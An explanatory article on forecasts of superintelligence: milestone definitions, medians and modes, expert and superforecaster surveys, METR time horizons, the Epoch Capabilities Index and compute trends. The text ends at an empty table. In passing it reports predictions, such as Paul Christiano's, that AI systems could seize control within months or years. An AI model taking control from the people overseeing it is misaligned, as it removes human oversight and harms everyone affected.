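# Forecasting superintelligence in the 2030s, and how surprises in AI capability should change the forecast

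## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but AI companies, research groups and prediction markets publish dates for it or for milestones on the way to it. Governments and investors have begun to plan around these dates. Some are as early as 2027, many fall in the 2030s, and a few are later than 2100.

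Part of that spread is real disagreement about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But it also traces much of the apparent disagreement to people using the same word for different things, which is easier to clear up.

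### Which milestone

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common term in these forecasts and the most loosely defined. It roughly means AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower bar. Small changes in wording can move the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

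Sarma and colleagues explain the 69 years between those answers by saying that businesses must adopt the machines before labour counts as automated. That explanation is doubtful, because the second question, as it appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), was about occupations becoming fully automatable, and a machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job. More likely, most respondents had not thought hard about either question and the phrasing swayed them.

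The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Its members have mostly dropped the term AGI and instead forecast a sequence of narrower milestones, each with a test for whether it has been reached.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With no human coders, and 5% of its computing power running the AI, the company moves as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
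| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones | On 1% of the company's computing power, the AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the best human researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |
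| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do the same jobs, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

The limits on computing power matter because an AI that needed too much of it would be too expensive to replace anyone. The last test is the hardest to picture because no human would be expected to meet it. The group measures these gaps in standard deviations, so if the best human in a field is four above the median (about one person in 30,000), a superintelligence would have to be twelve above it. The group also acknowledges that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for the top two rungs are less certain than its dates for coding.

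One forecaster can give different years for different levels of AI capability, so two headlines that report different years can both be accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that around the start of 2026 Eli Lifland, who builds the group's models, had a median of early 2032 for Automated Coder. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as January 2035. Lifland's date for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the output of the group's own model, while the date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was about a year and a half earlier.

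Old forecasts need particular care because their targets vary. Until late 2025 the group's main coding milestone was the "superhuman coder", which was more demanding than Automated Coder. It had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best, each working 30 times faster and each copied 30 times. The group's record of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts since 2018 also mixes targets. The November 2020 entry gives a date for the "point of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome, while the November 2023 entry gives a date for automating 99% of remote jobs. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other things people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has some effect in the physical world and the time until AI is visibly in charge.

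### Median, mode and tail

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a milestone arrives. Forecasters can summarise that distribution as a single year in more than one way. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, and the mode is the single most likely year.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and spreads the other 43% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but by the forecaster's own probabilities it has an 80% chance of being wrong. The median falls three years later, in early 2030, because the first three years add up to only 48%.

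Distributions of this kind have a long right tail, meaning the later dates stretch out much further than the early ones, because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but could take fifty years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave full ranges for Automated Coder in August 2026, before evidence in the autumn shortened them. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Their 10% dates were five months apart and their 90% dates were forty years apart, but comparing their medians shows almost none of that difference.

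Some forecasts give a date without a clear probability, which makes them hard to compare with other forecasts and hard to score afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear what probability the company attaches to this.

The best-known confusion over these terms concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and then repeatedly improves itself, reaching superintelligence in about a year. Many readers took the title for a confident prediction, but 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already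 slipped to 2028, and that others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with roughly four chances in five that events would go slower. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode and also, Alexander admitted, because it would have been annoying to change. Lifland similarly said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that moving the date by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

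At the end of December 2025, the group released a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported that it had backed away from its earlier forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the mode of its old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one.

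The new figure reported in the newspapers came from running the model once with every input set to its middle value. This sometimes gives a noticeably different answer from the median, which is the middle date from thousands of runs with each uncertain input drawn at random. The newspapers also credited the result to Kokotajlo when it was his colleague Lifland's, because the group's website showed Lifland's inputs by default.

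Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later but wrong about the starting point, because the group had never been confident of 2027. The group accepted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It wrote to the publications, and the only one to answer denied any error, according to the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

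### With or without a slowdown

Governments or companies might decide to hold AI back. A forecaster can try to account for this and predict what will actually happen (an unconditional forecast), or predict when superintelligence would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed down (a conditional forecast).

For some time the AI Futures Project was inconsistent about whether its forecasts allowed for political delay. Its documentation implied that they did, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* resolved this by making the group's forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so quoting the date without that condition misstates their forecast.

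Some invented numbers show how much the condition can matter. Say a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of superintelligence before 2030 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of a serious slowdown at one in four. The unconditional probability is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%.

The same person, with the same view of the technology, can have a conditional median in the 2020s and an unconditional median in the 2030s. A large enough slowdown could move the date much later. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified deal between the United States and China that would forbid rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability. With that deal, superintelligence would come around 2040 instead of within a few years, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

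Conditional forecasts are probably more useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend them to governments, arguing that an official can't tell from a bare probability whether any action would change it. But conditional forecasts are harder to check. If a forecast assumes no slowdown and one happens, nobody will learn whether the original date was right.

### The quantities behind the dates

Most forecasts extend a trend in something researchers can measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it at about 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor, GPT-4, an increase of nearly 70 times. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often multiply the two to get effective compute. If a company uses ten times the compute with methods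 three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold.

Those are inputs. To measure the output, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions leak into training data, which inflates the scores. One response is to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. Another is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

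For a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, doubling time is a convenient measure of speed. The latest time horizon given in the AXRP interview was about 14 hours, and Lifland recalled that it had been perhaps two hours a year earlier. That sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings in a year, or one about every four months, which agrees with the 4 to 4.5 months that Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated in April 2026.

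A doubling time gives a date only together with a finishing line. Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs for Automated Coder make a tidy example. The measure is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 is no help at all, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the finishing line at an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and that leads to May 2028. (Kokotajlo's overall median was half a year sooner. The group's full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the work.)

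Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 adds only one doubling, about five months. Increasing the doubling time from five months to ten adds 21 months, which delays Automated Coder to early 2030.

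## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

In late 2026, the best-known individual forecasters mostly expect AI to match or overtake human researchers before 2030. Larger panels and surveys, all conducted earlier, put comparable milestones around the middle of the century. Almost no one in either group gives a date for superintelligence itself, so readers who want one have to estimate how long it would take to get there from these earlier milestones and add that to the forecast.

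The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the early end. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their forecasts became much earlier in three months, mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. In August Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the forecasts should have moved earlier but thinks they moved too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

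Mowshowitz also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He adds that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, predicted in an interview with Patel that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, Christiano spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano's forecasts don't directly imply a date for superintelligence, because an AI might seize control without being better than people at everything.

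Two founders of Google DeepMind have given dates for AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar, roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can, so the two forecasts are compatible.

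Larger groups give later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel's most recent AGI forecasts. The website Metaculus combines the forecasts of many volunteers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023.

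| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | – | November 2026 |
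| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months; high risk within three years | – | November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | – | November 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | – | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Within two to three years | – | October 2026 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, by the panel's definition | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 | The year assumes AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
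| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, by the panel's definition | 80% before 2100; median year 2047 | The year assumes AGI comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP public | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Median year 2037 | – | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weak" and "strong" AGI | About 2030 | – | Early 2026 |
| AI researchers | Machines better than humans at every task | Median year 2047 | – | 2023 |
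| AI researchers | Machines able to do every occupation | Median year 2116 | – | 2023 |

Some of these entries are imprecise. "By 2030" could mean before that year begins or before it ends, so a superintelligence built in June 2030 might or might not fit Patel's forecast. Mowshowitz usually describes superintelligence as AI that can do "approximately all of the things better than you", which is much easier than beating the best human in every field by a wide margin. The Metaculus entry is also approximate. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on capability thresholds like Metaculus's had moved from 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, even where the threshold included robotics. An AI could pass a fixed set of tests like these and still be unable to do most jobs.

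### Experts, superforecasters and the public

For the LEAP panel, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this agreement if it happened at all. They did not directly forecast when the system would arrive.

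The median expert answered 80% to the first part. On the second, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading over these results gives 2050 as the median and leaves out the condition. Putting it back changes the picture:

- by 2039, 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the experts' probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from two separate answers. The experts give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of the 2030s.

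Different definitions explain little of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the top human experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a good professional. So Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds by the end of 2027 to a system that needs more skill than the one the panel's experts give a 20% chance by 2039. Other parts of the panel's question do push its dates later, which might account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for thirty. The system has to be on sale at a limited price, a majority has to recognise it, and panellists were free to allow for a political slowdown.

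The panel's forecasts may differ partly because they are older. Its survey closed on 11 May 2026, six months before the METR report that led many other forecasters to revise their estimates. The next two waves covered other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is about catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is about possible benefits.

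The panel's expectations had already been rising slowly. It rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Superintelligence would presumably belong at that level, if it belongs on the scale at all, so these figures are probably the closest thing in the survey to a forecast of superintelligence in use.

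The public's most useful forecast is for a milestone much less advanced than superintelligence, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The public's median date was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. All three dates look late given that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or some six months at the pace Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated in April.

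### What a change of wording can do

The 2023 survey of researchers is history by now, since its respondents had not seen AI agents that could work for hours on their own. It is still widely quoted, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still counted it as the most recent large survey of its kind. (A newer survey of AI researchers has attracted attention for what they want. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier development.)

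The dates in the 2023 results, 2047 and 2116, differ because AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defined two milestones. High-level machine intelligence, the 2047 milestone, is AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour, the 2116 milestone, is the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

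AI that meets the first definition should also meet the second, and the second could be met earlier because a different specialised machine could do each job. Yet the researchers expected the second to be met later. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of meeting the first definition by 2027 and a 10% chance of meeting the second by 2037, a much smaller gap than the one between the medians. The answers were inconsistent as a group, though not necessarily for any individual, because different participants answered the two questions.

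Part of the reason may be that "every task" leads people to think about AI in general, while "every occupation" brings to mind particular jobs and whatever makes them hard to automate. The survey encouraged this by asking about specific occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all of them. Neither year deserves much weight by itself, but reporters have mostly quoted only one of them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers to both questions into one estimate and finds that the earlier, task-based figure had received far more coverage.

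Even with the definition fixed, the form of the question matters. The survey asked some participants for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. Effects of this kind can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues, which is enough to carry a median from one side of the 2030s to the other. It is also about as large as the best-known change in the survey's results, the 13 years by which the date for high-level machine intelligence moved forward between 2022 and 2023. That change still means something, because the wording stayed the same between the two years. (The date for full automation of labour moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.)

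The LEAP panel has had trouble with wording too. An early question asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick a given scenario as the best description of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of the scenario, which can be a very different number. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" should answer 25%, even if they think a majority will almost certainly not choose it. Readers objected and the institute corrected its report, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. The newer AGI question has a similar but smaller flaw, because a footnote in the write-up describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile given in the main text.

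### Who is answering

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey from the year before in which the median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers' date of 2047 for a milestone with nearly the same name. The definition was narrower, covering only cognitive tasks, but the respondents had also volunteered to fill in a survey about AI forecasting and were probably more excited or worried about AI than most.

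Staff at AI companies have the best information about the near future, because they use models that outsiders won't see for months. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of them wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, described the labs as "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people by almost every measure. Staff members' money and status also depend on the technology, and predicting an early date helps a company raise funds and recruit. But employees have other incentives, because an early date invites regulation, and the signatories were asking for government help with tools to slow AI down.

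Company leaders can benefit from suggesting that superintelligence will arrive early without committing to a date. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that the 2030s were likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. These claims are too vague to be proved wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers advice organisation, judges company leaders too optimistic, probably by only a few years, and suggests surveying AI researchers in general to reduce the selection effect.

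University researchers have less of a financial stake in AI companies than the companies' own researchers do, but they also see less of the unpublished work. Some have built careers on ideas that would matter less if larger versions of current systems were enough to reach superintelligence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Interviews like these can't settle whether that is because the academics knew less about the companies' work or because the company researchers were less impartial.

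The independent forecasters also have an incentive to predict early dates, because a group that warns about AI gets more attention if the danger is close. Lifland and colleagues use their new dates to argue for an urgent pause. But these forecasters publish numbers that critics can hold against them, and they have moved their dates later as well as earlier. Superforecasters made their names on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where careless answers hurt their records, but no one will score their date of 2047 for a long time. Most are not AI specialists, and they may lean on the general rule that dramatic change is rare, which would push their dates later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most, while AI experts were closer and company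 leaders had expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

Access to unreleased models helps a lot in forecasting 2027 but much less in forecasting 2039. Company insiders therefore deserve more weight on whether AI research will be automated in the 2020s than on what happens if it isn't.

### Reading a probability for the 2030s

A forecaster's probability that superintelligence arrives in a given decade is the probability that it arrives by the end of the decade minus the probability that it arrives before the decade begins. For example, if a forecaster gave superintelligence a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and an 80% chance by the end of 2039, the probability of it arriving in the 2030s would be 80% − 45% = 35%. The remaining 20% would cover it arriving later or never arriving.

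Based on those numbers, superintelligence is more likely in the next three years than in the ten years after that. But the forecaster's median is still in the 2030s, probably around 2031, because the cumulative probability is only 45% at the start of 2030.

If 2030 arrives without superintelligence, the 45% assigned to earlier dates is gone. Of the 55 points left, the 2030s hold 35:

(80% − 45%) ÷ (100% − 45%) = 35 ÷ 55 ≈ 64%.

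The forecaster's probability for the 2030s would then rise from 35% to 64% only because the earlier dates had been ruled out, though a newspaper could report that the forecaster had nearly doubled it. In practice the new figure would probably be different, because by 2030 the forecaster would also know how far AI had advanced. A figure of 64% would be too high if progress had stalled in 2027, and too low if AI was improving quickly and was just short of superintelligence.

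A forecaster may also give the 2030s a small probability either because they expect superintelligence before 2030 or because they doubt it will arrive by the end of 2039. Someone who gives 90% by the end of 2029 and 97% by the end of 2039 leaves 7% for the decade, and so does someone who gives 2% and 9%. If 2030 arrives without superintelligence, the first person's probability for the decade rises to 70%, while the second person's stays at about 7%.

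Few of the forecasts in the table give both of the numbers needed for this calculation. The LEAP experts give 20% by 2039, so their probability for the 2030s is 20% minus whatever they assign to the years before 2030. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which leaves 35–65% for everything after that, and some of that belongs to 2028 and 2029. Even the forecasters with the earliest dates could therefore still give the 2030s a sizeable share.

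## What do the trends in AI capability say?

The forecasters with the earliest dates rely heavily on one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The chart appeals to people partly because hours of human work are easier to picture than points on a test, though they are also easy to misread.

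### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a computer can mark. For most tasks, METR sets the length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

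The researchers then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's results. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half. A comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread, gives METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points make k about 0.8, so on a task twice as long as its horizon GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time.

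A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Somebody who already knew the project would often need much less time.

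### How fast the horizon is growing

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has the same seven months for the whole period, but a faster pace in recent years:

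| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The columns differ mostly because they are based on different tasks. On the new set, the measured horizon was 57% shorter for one version of GPT-4 and 55% longer for GPT-5, so the increase from one to the other became steeper even though neither model had changed.

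The bigger problem was a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and estimated the rest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

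METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to its tests, then published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the original trend, but a little slower than the 89-day doubling time in the January table.

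METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals got the harder tasks, which the analysis did not test.

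In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a different distortion. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3½ minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour in early 2025. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 therefore probably came from AI crossing this easy range, which is a reason to trust the most recent doublings more than the earlier ones.

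The British government's AI Security Institute tracks a separate trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using cybersecurity tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the revised trend. Two organisations using different tasks have thus both found doubling times of about four months, although both measured skills that AI companies work hard to improve.

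### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a wider range of tests. It follows a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) for comparing models whose abilities are too far apart for any single test to measure. Easy benchmarks can't distinguish between today's models, and older models would all have scored near zero on hard ones.

The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

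1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With a slope (a) of 1, a model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%, and a model two units higher should score 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. If an old model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new one took benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that a score can be estimated from any subset of the benchmarks.

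METR uses the same kind of curve, but it bases difficulty on human working time, while the ECI infers difficulty from the AI scores. The ECI therefore has no natural unit, so Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That interval is about a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

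The best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal version of the index, the AECI, has risen roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Comparing these rates assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this is true of a thermometer but not of any measure of AI capability, so statements about exponential progress or a slowdown may reflect the choice of scale more than changes in AI. Lewis is right that the index can't settle such questions alone. The objection has less force when forecasting when AI will pass a particular test, because that date doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale.

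### Chips, training compute and algorithms

Trends in AI results could change without warning, so forecasters also look at the inputs that produce them, such as computing power. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Whether factories and power stations can sustain that growth matters mostly for the 2030s.

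More chips don't necessarily lead to bigger training runs, because companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training compute grew nearly 70-fold from GPT-3 in mid-2020 to GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 4.6 times a year. If that rate had continued, a leading model in late 2026 would have needed around 6 × 10²⁷ operations to train.

Anthropic apparently used far less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates have typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. A model at the 10²⁶ limit would have used only five times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of about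 1.5 times a year. This evidence covers only one company, and some of its models may have used more compute, but it casts doubt on forecasts that treat training compute as the main driver of progress.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is 2.6 doublings. If training compute grows 4.6 times a year, it adds another 2.2 doublings, and algorithms would account for a little over half of the total. If it grows only 1.5 times a year, it adds 0.6, and the algorithms' share would be about four fifths. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that this share is 60% to 80%.

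The sixfold figure is less certain than it looks, because some improvements have a large effect only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves about 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Measured efficiency then depends on the size of model chosen for the comparison, and part of the gain attributed to algorithms comes from the extra compute that made them worthwhile. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

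### From a week to a year

Suppose the 50% horizon in late November 2026 was one working week, or 40 hours. A working month of 160 hours is two doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in about 7 months and one-year tasks in about 20 months. At the older pace of 7 months per doubling, it would take 14 months and nearly 40 months.

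The table also includes two other end points. One is a ten-year task, roughly a year's work for a team of ten if they could divide it perfectly. The other is a one-year task with an 80% success rate. The starting horizon for that one is about 5.5 times shorter, if the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still applies. In the "speeding up" columns, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

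| End point | 3.6 months, steady | 3.6 months, speeding up | 7 months, steady | 7 months, speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
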